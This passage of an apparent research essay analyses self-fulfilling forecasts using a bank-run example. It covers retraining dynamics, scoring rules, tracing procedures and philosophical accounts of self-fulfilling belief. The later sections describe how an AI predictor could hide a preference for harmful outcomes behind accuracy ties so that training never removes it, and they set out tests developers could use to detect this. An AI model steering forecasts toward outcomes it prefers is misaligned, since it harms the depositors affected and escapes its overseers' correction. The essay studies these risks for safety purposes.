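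In practice, many of them come from learning from too few outcomes. If the newspaper learns from one bank at a time with small gradient steps, the curvature g′(p) of the honest score multiplies both the average step and the random part of the step, so random movements are larger where the curvature is high. The barrier is then approximately proportional to the integral of |f(p) − p| / (g′(p)·p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) stands for the variance of a single outcome.

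For the original response map and the quadratic score, the barrier out of 0.1 is about 3.4 times the barrier out of 0.9. For the strictly proper rule with honest score G(p) = e^(4(1 − p)), whose curvature is highest at low forecasts, the barrier out of 0.9 is about 1.8 times the barrier out of 0.1. With this rule, the forecast for the same bank and depositors would be near 0.9 most of the time in the long run. The scoring rule can therefore change where small steps lead when outcomes are noisy, though not when they are measured exactly.

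Many learning methods also take smaller and smaller steps. Treutlein and Hudson discuss a predictor, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, that trains on the average of its past losses. They prove that if its forecasts converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1, that number is a fixed point. In a simple version, the forecast is the fraction of past banks that suffered a run. After a hundred banks, one more outcome changes this fraction by at most one percentage point, so the errors fade and the newspaper's forecast eventually stays on one side of 0.6. The first few outcomes can decide which side, because the forecast after the first bank is 1 if that bank suffered a run and 0 if it did not.

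### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, there may be no landscape. Suppose a newspaper forecasts which of a bank's three branches, A, B or C, will be busiest. Customers avoid the branch they expect to be busiest, going to B instead of A, C instead of B, and A instead of C. If the newspaper gives A, B and C chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true chances become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and retraining makes these the next forecast. The forecast after that is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the next round returns to the first. The only self-consistent forecast gives each branch one third, and retraining from this starting point never reaches it.

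A potential can't describe this movement. Around any closed loop in a landscape, the climbs and descents cancel, but here the depositors' response keeps pushing the forecast in the same direction around the loop. With only two outcomes this problem can't arise, because a forecast that leaves 0.1 and comes back has to return along the same line. Without a potential, we can still ask how unlikely a sequence of errors must be to carry the forecast from one fixed point to another, but we have to find the easiest of all possible routes instead of comparing heights. For example, *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) compares how hard it is to escape from two such regions by the easiest route.

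The condition for stability also changes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining converges from nearby forecasts if every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes has absolute value less than 1. In the branches example, the relevant eigenvalues have absolute value exactly 1, so the forecast neither approaches the fixed point nor moves away from it. If the newspaper moves its forecast only a tenth of the way toward the retrained one each time, the forecast spirals in to one third for each branch.

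The scoring rule can matter here even without errors, because the curvature of the honest score is now a matrix and can change the direction of a gradient step as well as its length. Two developers who start with the same forecast and face the same public could therefore reach different fixed points if they chose different strictly proper rules.

### Strong influence and regularisation

Most guarantees for retraining require the forecast's influence to be weak enough that there is only one fixed point. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what happens when the influence is strong. In his basic setup, the average outcome is αf* + βh, where f* is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, h is the model's prediction, and α and β are weights. For a video platform, f* might be the quality of each video, and β the extra viewing from displaying it prominently.

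If β is between −1 and 1, retraining on squared error converges. For example, if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, the prediction settles on quality. When the influence is stronger, Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions (regularisation). With a penalty of strength δ, the next prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, and retraining converges whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ.

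This doesn't solve the selection problem, because the basic model has only one fixed point. A straight line crosses the diagonal once, or not at all if β is 1 and α isn't zero. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses by measuring predictions on another scale. For yes-or-no events, for example, he makes the log odds of the event a linear function of the log odds of the prediction. That model also has a single fixed point if we exclude predictions of 0 and 1, whose log odds are infinite. With strong positive influence and no penalty, retraining moves towards 0 or 1, depending on where it starts.

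Regularisation also makes the forecast inaccurate. Once the forecast settles, the average outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction. This is harmless for ranking videos, since shrinking every prediction by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Hardt also shows how to recover the accurate prediction from two rounds of retraining. But the size of the number matters when the forecast is the probability of a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularised scoring rules because of this inaccuracy. Such rules are no longer proper, so they reward false reports even about events that the forecaster can't influence.

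A penalty would select one forecast for the bank by eliminating the others. If the newspaper divided each measured chance by 1.03 before announcing it, the upper two resting points would disappear. Retraining would end at about 0.095 from any start, and the true chance would be about 0.098. If the newspaper instead divided the probability of no run by 1.08, only a resting point near 0.92 would remain. A developer could make either adjustment just to keep training stable, without noticing that the adjustment determined whether the bank would probably survive. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation can eliminate meaningful equilibria.

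Hardt also applies his model to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions of themselves. If a fixed fraction of each training set is fresh human data, the language model approaches the distribution of that data from any starting point. With 10% fresh data, its distance from that distribution falls by a tenth each round. With no fresh data, the idealised language model never changes, so every starting point is a fixed point.

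### Learning with no regret

Another approach does not require forecasts to converge. A learner's regret is the extra score it could have earned with the best alternative in hindsight, holding the outcomes fixed. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that if we pick at random from all the models such an algorithm has announced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better, on average, on the data the mixture produced. They assume nothing about how people respond, so the result holds even when no single stable model exists. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever,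 but retraining on the whole history produces forecasts that gather around 0.5.

This generality has a drawback, because a stable mixture needn't consist of accurate forecasts. Suppose the newspaper tossed a coin each week to decide whether to announce 0.2 or 0.8. The true chances would be 0.158 and 0.821, so both forecasts would be wrong. But the newspaper's quadratic score would average about 0.72, while anyone who had to give the same forecast every week could average only about 0.5. The coin-tossing newspaper therefore passes the test for a stable mixture, as does any mixture of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

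Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter comparison, with an alternative forecaster that sees each announcement and knows what chance of a run it will produce. They prove that, under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average gap between p and f(p) does. The coin-tossing newspaper fails this test. A newspaper that switched between 0.1 and 0.9 would pass, so even the stricter test shows only that the forecasts become accurate, not which accurate forecasts result.

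Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of models a developer has to try on the public. For a model with d parameters and an allowed error of ε, their method needs a number of trials roughly proportional to d·log(1/ε). They also show that a developer can replace a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture with its average if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence is weak. The bank doesn't meet the second condition, because the slope of f exceeds 1 around the middle. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, but a forecast of 0.5 produces a true chance of 0.476.

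### How hard a fixed point is to find

If influence is strong, even finding one stable model can be very difficult. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem becomes PPAD-complete as soon as influence slightly exceeds the level at which retraining is sure to converge. This puts it in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no fast method. The result holds even for squared error and a straight-line response, if each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. (Hardt's straight-line model has no such limits, so solving a set of linear equations is enough.)

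Finding a fixed point is difficult when the predictor has many parameters. For a single yes-or-no forecast, the newspaper can find one by repeatedly halving an interval. It tries 0.5 and gets a true chance of 0.476. The curve is above the diagonal at 0 and below it at 0.5, so a fixed point lies between them, and the newspaper tries 0.25 next. About twenty trials locate the fixed point to within a millionth.

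In the bank example this search ends at 0.1. It would have ended at the upper fixed point if the response to 0.5 had been slightly above 0.5 instead of slightly below. A predictor that knew the response map could do the search internally and publish only the result, and readers could not tell that the choice came from the search method. Treutlein and Hudson expect that, in general, the fixed point such a predictor reports depends on its starting point and on the details of how it searches.

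### Does reaching a forecast justify it?

A critic could object that this explains why a newspaper ends up announcing 0.1 but not why it should. The same theory would explain equally well why the newspaper reached 0.9 if it had started at 0.65.

The objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a deployed system will do. That person is right to study the response map, the starting forecast and the training method. The objection is also a weaker argument against rejecting 0.6. A newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast can't stay at 0.6, since an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in roughly 23 rounds. This is a practical reason to avoid 0.6, but only for forecasters who have to learn from their own results.

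The objection succeeds for the choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Both forecasts survive small errors, and the side of 0.6 on which retraining started is not a reason to want the forecast it reached. A higher barrier isn't a reason either. It makes a forecast harder to dislodge, which can help or harm depositors depending on whether the forecast is good for them.

Retraining can also do harm before it converges. Starting from 0.55, it takes fifteen rounds to come within 0.005 of 0.1. If each forecast went to the depositors of a new bank, between four and five of the fifteen banks would suffer a run on average, compared with one or two if the newspaper had announced 0.1 from the start. A newspaper that already knew it would end at 0.1 would have no reason to publish the intermediate forecasts, but it would need some other reason to choose 0.1.

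## Can prior beliefs or norms of rational belief settle the choice?

A prior belief can settle the choice, but a different prior can settle it differently, so the newspaper would need a reason to start from a particular one. Most norms of rational belief rule out inaccurate forecasts but permit all three accurate ones.

### From a prior to a forecast

Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure turns a prior into an equilibrium. In the oracle game it selected 0.1 over 0.9 when the players began with expectations spread evenly between the two. A simpler version with one equation makes it easier to see what other priors would do. Let m be the prior forecast, the probability of a run that the newspaper has in mind before it considers how depositors will react to its announcement. The newspaper then follows the solution of

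p = (1 − t)·m + t·f(p)

as t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the solution is simply m. As t grows, the prior counts for less and the depositors' reaction counts for more. At t = 1 only the reaction is left, so p = f(p).

If m is 0.5, the path passes 0.4 at t = 0.69, 0.3 at t = 0.79 and 0.2 at t = 0.88, and it ends at 0.1.

In the bank example, the path always ends where retraining from m would end. To see why, we can solve the equation for t:

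t = (m − p) / (m − f(p)).

Suppose m lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Since f(p) is below p in that range, every p between 0.1 and m has a value of t between 0 and 1. t is 0 at p = m and 1 at p = 0.1, so the path leads from m to 0.1 without meeting another fixed point. Similar reasoning takes any m below 0.1 to 0.1 and any m above 0.6 to 0.9. The boundary is therefore at 0.6, as it is for the basins of attraction.

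The two methods can give different results when forecasts defeat themselves. In the earlier example of the careful regulator, where f has a slope of −1.5 around a fixed point at 0.5, retraining from 0.52 moved further and further from the fixed point, while tracing from 0.52 ends at it. Tracing also happens entirely before publication, so depositors never see the intermediate forecasts.

We can reach any Nash equilibrium by choosing the right prior. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, shows that the procedure leads to each one from at least one prior. In the bank example, this includes 0.6, since a newspaper that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there. *Log Tracing*, part of the documentation for the equilibrium-computing program sgamesolver, describes the same pattern for a logarithmic version of the procedure, in which only isolated priors lead to an unstable equilibrium.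 It suggests trying many priors to find several equilibria of one game, rather than to select one.

With more than two players, the original procedure can also end at an equilibrium that would not survive small mistakes by the players. Cao and Dang (2022) correct this in *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium*, but their variant still starts from a prior. It would not narrow the newspaper's choice either, because all three equilibria of the oracle game survive small mistakes.

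### Where would the prior come from?

Harsanyi and Selten hoped to derive the prior from the game itself, so that every player would arrive at the same one. Van Damme quotes John Nash's earlier version of this ambition, that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know it should have no reason to act against it.

A neutral prior depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the newspaper treats a run and no run as equally likely, the prior probability of a run is 0.5, which leads to 0.1. If it instead treats a quiet week, a run that the bank survives and a run that destroys it as equally likely, the prior probability of a run is 2/3, and the same procedure leads to 0.9. Neither way of dividing the possibilities is more neutral than the other.

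The newspaper could instead try to work out the prior from what it knows about depositors. But Oesterheld and colleagues define f(p) as the predictor's belief once it has announced p, so to get an overall probability of a run, the newspaper also needs to know how likely it is to make each announcement. If it thinks it will announce 0.1 with probability 0.4 and 0.9 with probability 0.6, the overall probability of a run is 0.58, and tracing leads to 0.1. If it is more than 62.5% sure that it will announce 0.9, the overall probability is above 0.6, and tracing leads to 0.9.

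A newspaper that knows it uses this procedure can also predict the result. If it is certain that it will announce 0.9, then m is 0.9 and the procedure returns 0.9. The same is true of 0.1 and 0.6. A prior that matches the procedure's result must already be a fixed point, and all three values meet this condition. The procedure therefore contributes less to the choice among them when the newspaper knows more about itself.

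The philosopher Grant Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, finds a similar circularity in the theory of belief. He imagines a mind reader who measures your credence c in an event, meaning your degree of belief that it will happen, and then sets the event's chance to f(c). A belief that someone can read works like a published forecast. If you know your credence is c, you also know the chance is f(c). David Lewis's Principal Principle requires your credence to match a chance you know, so c must equal f(c). When several credences meet this condition, Reaber calls the choice among them the "fixed point selection problem".

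The standard Bayesian answer is to conditionalise, which means that when you learn something, you adopt the credence you already had on the supposition that it was true. So if the newspaper learns the response map, it should announce the probability of a run that it had already assigned on the supposition that it would learn this map. Reaber calls this answer "frustratingly uninformative" and also thinks it's slightly wrong.

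Suppose the newspaper was 99% sure that it would carelessly print 0 after learning the map. Then its probability of a run, given that it learns the map, should have been close to f(0) = 0.081. But announcing 0.081 produces a chance of 0.093, so 0.081 isn't a fixed point and a rational newspaper wouldn't announce it. A Bayesian could reply that what the newspaper learns must include how it will react to the news, but then the newspaper has to know its reaction before it can calculate it.

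Reaber is inclined to think that rationality offers no informative rule for choosing a fixed point, though he admits that his arguments are weak. Past experience might still give the newspaper a prior. If it has faced fifty banks like this one and always ended up at the lowest fixed point, it has good evidence that it will do so again. Reaber distrusts arguments of this kind because someone who had always ended up at an inaccurate credence could use the same reasoning to justify another inaccurate credence.

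The newspaper could also start from the baseline, the probability of a run when it announces nothing informative. That probability doesn't depend on the forecast, so starting there avoids the circularity. But someone still has to decide that the baseline is the right place to start.

### When every credence is accurate

Philosophers have looked for norms that would pick a credence directly, without a prior. Hilary Greaves described a pure test case in 2013. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of making it always equals his credence that he will. The response map is f(p) = p, so every credence from 0 to 1 is self-consistent.

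Tracing doesn't help Bob, because he ends with whatever credence he started with. With this map, the solution is p = m for every t below 1, and at t = 1 every credence is a solution.

One proposal is that Bob should have the credence with the highest expected accuracy. Under the quadratic score, expected accuracy rises from 0.5 for a credence of 0.5 to 1 for a credence of 0 or 1. Bob should therefore be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and both have the same expected accuracy. He has an excellent reason to prefer success, because he wants to live, but that reason has nothing to do with accuracy.

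For the bank, this proposal rejects 0.6 and leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied. Reaber concludes more generally that accuracy favours the fixed points farthest from 1/2, whatever the response map. He considers whether a more cautious measure of accuracy could avoid this conclusion by penalising confident errors so heavily that a credence of 0.5 scores better than an accurate credence of 0.99. But 0.5 would then score better even if the chance were 0.99 regardless of what you believed, so the measure would reward you for ignoring a chance you knew. He assumes here that a credence of 0.5 is equally accurate whether or not the event happens, which rules out outcome bonuses. Reaber finds it implausible that rationality should require extreme credences, but he gives no further argument against such a requirement.

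The stronger objection is that a believer who maximises accuracy will accept bribes, giving up accuracy in one belief to gain more in others. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten other children are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 0.5. That probability rises as her confidence falls, and it reaches 1 if she is certain that no child is in front of her.

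If Emily believes that the child in front of her exists, the best she can do for the other ten is a credence of 0.5 in each, and her squared errors add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that the first child exists, her error is 1 for that child and 0 for the others. She therefore lowers her total error from 2.5 to 1 by denying what she can see.

Under the logarithmic rule, Emily would receive an infinite penalty if she were certain that the child she sees isn't there. But she could still reduce her expected penalty from about 6.9 to about 4.2 by lowering her credence that the child is there to 0.05. Greaves looked at several ways of maximising expected accuracy and found none that matched our judgements about rationality in every case.

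Defenders of accuracy reply that beliefs should fit the world, and that a believer deserves no credit for changing the world to fit their beliefs. They conclude that we should hold the facts fixed when we compare credences, which makes Emily's denial just a mistake. This reply turns the believer from a score maximiser into an accuracy-only predictor. But if Bob's credence is 0.3, his chance of success is 0.3, and with that chance held fixed no other credence is more accurate. The same holds for 0.7 or any other number. So holding the facts fixed removes the reason to take the bribe, but it also leaves no basis for choosing among self-consistent credences.

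As a compromise, Emily could first discard every set of credences that fails the test with the facts held fixed, and use expected accuracy only to choose among the rest. She would then not deny that the child she can see is there. But Bob's credence would still go to 0 or 1, and the newspaper would still face a tie between 0.1 and 0.9. A milder form of the problem also remains, since a believer who follows the compromise still prefers a predictable world to an unpredictable one, and it's hard to see why rational belief should include that preference.

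### What the evidence permits

Evidentialists hold that only evidence determines what we should believe. But Bob's evidence is that his chance will match his credence, and that doesn't favour any particular credence. Tal and Silva's *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* describes the evidence in such cases as adjusting itself to whatever we decide to believe.

Tal and Silva examine a proposal that gives evidence a larger role. Under this proposal, your evidence determines the attitude you should first adopt, and you should then immediately switch to a different, stable one. If the newspaper's evidence put the chance of a run at 0.3 before anyone had read a forecast, it would adopt 0.3, notice that announcing 0.3 would make the forecast wrong, and move to a fixed point. With three fixed points, it would also need a rule for choosing among them. Tal and Silva conclude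 that the proposal has a serious drawback because it requires people to adopt beliefs that they must immediately abandon. They think that anyone willing to accept this might as well keep a simpler form of evidentialism.

The alternative is to accept that several beliefs are permissible. This contradicts Uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a given proposition rational. Matthew Kopec used self-fulfilling beliefs to argue against Uniqueness in 2015. He and Michael Titelbaum later gave an example in which God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Whichever you believe is certain to be true, so it's hard to say what would be wrong with believing it.

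Raleigh (2017), in *Another argument against uniqueness*, bases a similar argument on the general principle that you may hold any belief you know would be true if you held it. He extends the principle to degrees of belief, the form a forecaster needs. In the bank example, it would permit 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but not 0.5.

A defender of Uniqueness could insist that you must suspend judgment about the rain. Drake (2017), in *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth*, answers that much of the support for Uniqueness comes from the idea that truth matters to rational belief, and the more truth matters, the harder it is to forbid a belief that is guaranteed to be true. The newspaper could suspend judgment only by publishing nothing, since a forecast of 0.5 would be wrong.

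In *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, Ross (2021) rejects four supposed counterexamples but accepts the one about rain. He saves Uniqueness by limiting it to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether you have them. He argues that people accept Uniqueness mainly because they dislike arbitrary beliefs, and that the rain case doesn't involve the kind of arbitrariness that worries them. Other philosophers go further and say that rational belief is only about tracking truths that don't depend on our minds, so its norms don't apply to self-fulfilling beliefs.

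These views disagree about whether the newspaper is rationally permitted to announce 0.9 or merely not forbidden to. The disagreement makes no difference to the choice of forecast, because even the strongest surviving defence of Uniqueness doesn't cover forecasts that affect their own accuracy.

### Freedom to believe

William James argued in the nineteenth century that we may take advantage of this freedom. His example was a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. David Velleman defends a similar freedom in his theory of intention, which holds that intending to do something is, roughly, believing that you will do it, and that the belief helps make itself true. For example, you don't need evidence that you'll go to the shop before you decide to go.

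According to Reaber, Velleman's critics insist that a rational belief must be a response to evidence, while Velleman thinks they are generalising from ordinary cases in which believing something doesn't make it true. Reaber cautiously sides with Velleman. If your credence isn't at a fixed point, you can become rational only by moving to one, so it would be odd if that move were irrational. Forbidding it would also have no clear purpose, because the new belief would be as accurate and as well calibrated as any other.

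Reaber sees no reason why such a move couldn't be rational both before and after it happens, though he admits he has no decisive argument for this. Suppose the newspaper knows it will announce either 0.1 or 0.9 and thinks each equally likely. Its probability of a run is then 0.5, which is correct, although it would be wrong if published. When the newspaper picks 0.1, its probability of a run drops to 0.1, which is also correct. Its beliefs were accurate at every stage, and it changed them without receiving any new evidence about the bank.

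But permission to pick a forecast isn't a reason to pick one over another. In one of Reaber's examples, a decision may take the place of such a reason. The king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Each morning you read a prisoner's file, the king measures your credence that the prisoner will be executed, and he then has the prisoner executed with exactly that probability. At first you would probably try to predict what will happen. After many days, Reaber suggests, you might think of yourself as deciding the prisoner's fate. Reaber leaves open whether you would be right to think so.

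### Ratifiable forecasts

In decision theory, ratifiability is a test for choices that are also evidence about the world. Richard Jeffrey devised it for problems in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a guess about your choice. A choice is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally settled on it, no alternative would be better.

Suppose depositors act the night before publication, on a reliable guess about what the newspaper has decided to print. If the newspaper has chosen 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.476, and changing the number can no longer affect the bank. The newspaper would score better by printing 0.476, so 0.5 isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Ratifiability is a single-agent version of Nash equilibrium, in which the agent must be content with her choice given what it indicates about the world.

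The result changes if depositors wait for the printed number, because a last-minute change to the forecast would then affect the run. A score maximiser would account for that effect, so only its highest-scoring announcement would be ratifiable. Under the quadratic score, that announcement is that a run is certain. An accuracy-only predictor would ignore the effect, so its ratifiable forecasts would still be the three fixed points. Ratifiability therefore excludes no accurate forecast for the accuracy-only predictor, which is the one with a selection problem.

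### Deliberating from a starting credence

In 1990, Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a process by which you can choose among such options. You begin with credences about what you will do. You work out which option looks best given those credences, become a little more confident that you will choose it, and repeat until your credences stop changing. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that rational deliberation should end at such a point. The causal decision theorist James Joyce argues that you should continue until then because your own inclinations are evidence about the world, and you shouldn't act while there is still evidence you could use without losing anything.

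Suppose the newspaper again assigns probability 0.4 to announcing 0.1 and probability 0.6 to announcing 0.9. Its probability of a run is then 0.58, so 0.58 looks like the best forecast. It becomes slightly more confident that it will announce 0.58, which would make the chance of a run f(0.58) = 0.575. This slightly lowers its probability of a run, and with it the forecast that looks best. In general, each step moves the probability of a run from q a little way towards f(q). Deliberation therefore follows the same course as retraining in small steps, but it happens inside the predictor. In this case it ends at 0.1.

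The end point also depends on which forecasts the newspaper is willing to consider. The starting credence that leads to 0.1 when every number is available leads to 0.9 when the newspaper considers only 0.1 and 0.9. When the probability of a run is 0.58, the forecast of 0.9 has an expected quadratic score of 0.308, compared with 0.052 for 0.1. The newspaper therefore grows more confident that it will announce 0.9, which makes a run more likely, and deliberation ends at 0.9.

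Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that you can assign probabilities to your own options while you are deciding among them. If they are right, the process has no starting point. An AI system's developers could avoid this by estimating from the outside what the system is likely to announce, but then they would be supplying the credence that determines the result.

### Does a starting credence justify the forecast?

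Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce can explain why a predictor should end at a fixed point, but the predictor's starting credence determines which one it reaches. A Bayesian might accept this, because all Bayesian reasoning begins from some prior, and people who start with different priors are often equally rational.

Bayesians can usually tolerate different priors because shared evidence brings people's beliefs closer together. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a coin is fair will agree after enough tosses. Here the evidence reinforces the disagreement. A newspaper that starts at 0.55 announces 0.1, and about one in ten of the banks it covers suffers a run. A newspaper that starts at 0.65 announces 0.9, and nine in ten of its banks suffer one. Both newspapers' forecasts match the observed frequencies, and the longer their records grow, the less reason either has to doubt its starting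 point.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are dangerous because they come true, so people and machines receive no signal that anything went wrong in making them. Their example is a 1968 school experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. The researchers had actually chosen the pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Later reviewers warn against overstating the size of such effects, but a teacher who checked the prediction against the results would have found it confirmed, even though it had no evidence behind it.

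The newspaper's prior could be just as baseless. If the newspaper used a faulty model of the bank's finances and got a prior of 0.7, when sound analysis would have given 0.5, it would announce 0.9 instead of 0.1, and no one could ever detect the fault from its record.

The two newspapers can agree about everything. Each may know the whole response map and accept that the other's forecast is accurate for the banks the other covers. If both had to forecast for the same new bank, neither could point to a fact the other had missed.

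## When would the predictor's own preferences decide?

If no fact favours 0.1 or 0.9, even a slight preference about what happens to the bank is enough to make a predictor choose one over the other, without lowering its score. It would choose 0.6 only if its preference outweighed the loss of score. But a predictor that keeps choosing the same side doesn't necessarily have a preference, because its scoring rule, its starting point or a habit learned from data can lead to the same choice.

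### How strong must the preference be?

A predictor "prefers" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it ranks forecasts partly by how likely they make that outcome. Suppose it considers only accurate forecasts and announces the one with the highest value of

A(p) + w·L(p),

where A(p) is its measure of accuracy, L(p) is the probability of the preferred outcome once it has announced p, and w is the weight of the preference.

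If A is the honest quadratic score and the preferred outcome is a run, w works like an outcome bonus. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie on score, but the preference adds 0.8w more at 0.9, so any positive weight, even one millionth, leads the predictor to announce 0.9. A predictor with an equally slight preference for calm announces 0.1. Both predictors have an expected score of 0.82, so training on that score creates no pressure against either preference.

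Like the bonus, a preference for a run can't make the predictor choose 0.6, but other preferences can. Suppose the predictor prefers that a regulator inspect the bank, and the regulator does so only when the published chance of a run is between 0.3 and 0.7. L is then 1 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0 for the other two, so the predictor chooses 0.6 only if 0.52 + w is more than 0.82. This requires a weight above 0.3, or above about 0.35 under the logarithmic rule. Training on the scores from such banks would tend to weaken this preference.

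These thresholds depend on how the predictor measures accuracy. If it minimises the regret from not having announced the true probability, all three accurate forecasts have zero regret, and even the slightest preference for an inspection leads it to announce 0.6. If it maximises its score instead, its best announcement at the high end scores about 0.048 more than its best at the low end, so a preference for calm changes its choice only if its weight exceeds about 0.056.

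In practice, a near tie in expected score protects a preference almost as well as an exact tie. At a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9, chance gives the quadratic score a standard deviation of 0.48. If one forecast's expected score were 0.01 higher than the other's, a developer comparing a predictor that gives 0.1 with one that gives 0.9 would need about 4,600 forecasts from each for that difference to equal the standard error.

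With historical records, a preference doesn't need a tie. Like an outcome bonus, a preference of any weight has no effect on forecasts of events the predictor can't influence.

This argument explains how a preference could survive training. It gives no reason to expect that training would create one.

### Four explanations for the same forecast

Suppose a newspaper covers many banks, each with self-consistent forecasts of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and its AI always announces 0.9. The AI may be choosing the forecast with the best score, since an accurate 0.9 earns 0.82 and an accurate 0.2 earns only 0.68. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this incentive remains even under scoring rules designed to keep a score maximiser nearly honest. The AI may also reach 0.9 because it starts its search for a forecast above 0.6. It may have learned a habit from its data, such as giving high numbers or expecting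 troubled banks to fail, or it may prefer that bank runs happen.

A prediction can cause harm even if the predictor has no preference for that harm. For example, King and Mertens quote a warning by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale that a low credit score raises the cost of a person's future borrowing, which makes insolvency more likely.

To find out why the AI announces 0.9, a developer could start its search at 0.3 instead of 0.7, ask it for the chance of no run instead of the chance of a run, or retrain it with 0.25 deducted from its score whenever a run happens. The table gives the true chance of a run after each change, assuming that the AI had only one reason for announcing 0.9.

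| Reason for announcing 0.9 | Start at 0.3 | Ask about no run | Deduct 0.25 for a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable outcomes score higher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The search always starts at 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Habit of giving high numbers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Habit of expecting runs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score plus a preference for runs, weight 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the AI is asked for the chance that there is no run, the accurate answers are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. A search that starts at 0.7 now ends at 0.8, and an AI that tends to give high numbers also picks 0.8. In both cases the chance of a run falls to 0.2.

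The last two rows of the table are identical, but a larger deduction would make them differ. An AI that only compares scores switches to 0.2 once the deduction exceeds 0.2, while an AI that also prefers runs with weight w switches once the deduction exceeds 0.2 + w, which is 0.3 in the table. The developer could therefore measure the preference by raising the deduction until the AI switched. But retraining might change the preference she is trying to measure, and an accuracy-only predictor that uses its preference just to break ties would ignore a deduction of any size.

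The developer can also distinguish a preference from a habit by asking about something else that affects the bank. Suppose the developer asks how many people will be queuing outside at noon, and forecasts of 20 and 200 would each come true if made, but only the longer queue would start a run. An AI that prefers runs has a reason to say 200, while an AI that only has a habit of answering "0.9" to questions about runs does not.

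Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest a sign of intention that fits this test: reliably producing an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. If the developer asked twenty such questions, an AI that chose at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of always picking the answer that causes a run. She would have to vary whether the higher or the lower number caused the run, because otherwise a high starting point would give the same result as a preference. If an AI still picked the run every time, it would make little difference to depositors whether we called this a preference or a very general habit.

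### Finding a fixed point without a goal

The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary prediction machine from a story that Abram Demski published in October 2019. Two days later, John Maxwell offered a prize for explanations of what could go wrong with a version that has no special awareness of itself, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several ways such a machine could arrive at a self-consistent forecast without aiming for one.

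One way requires only a belief that some predictor is always right. Suppose the machine forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising whatever seems implausible. If a trusted predictor in the story turns out to be wrong, that seems implausible, so the machine changes the prediction. Depositors in the story then react differently, which makes the new prediction wrong too, and the machine revises again. It can stop when the prediction and the events agree. The trusted predictor could be the machine itself or a different system.

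In reply to a comment, Maxwell concedes that this won't always work, because a revision that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. But a story with a self-consistent forecast will still be among the most plausible, so a thorough search will tend to find one. A machine that writes a million stories and discards those with false predictions would be left with self-fulfilling prophecies, even though its instructions don't mention them.

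Another way is through simulation. Suppose the machine simulates a copy of itself with less computing power, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until one copy crashes. The copy above it predicts what would happen without a forecast. The next copy up predicts how people would react to that prediction, and each further copy does the same for the one below. This amounts to retraining inside the machine, starting from the baseline. If the chance of a bank run without a forecast is 0.5, ten further layers lower the forecast to about 0.12, but if it is 0.7, the forecasts rise towards 0.9.

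Two predictors can also reach self-consistent forecasts together. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a system that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each system forecasts as if people will read the other's forecast but not its own. Each therefore corrects for the effect of the other's forecast, and both can stop correcting only when their forecasts are self-consistent.

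So when a 0.9 forecast of a bank run comes true, it is weak evidence that the newspaper's AI has a goal, even if the AI makes the same choice for every bank. But the run harms depositors just as much if nobody intended it.

### What have experiments tested?

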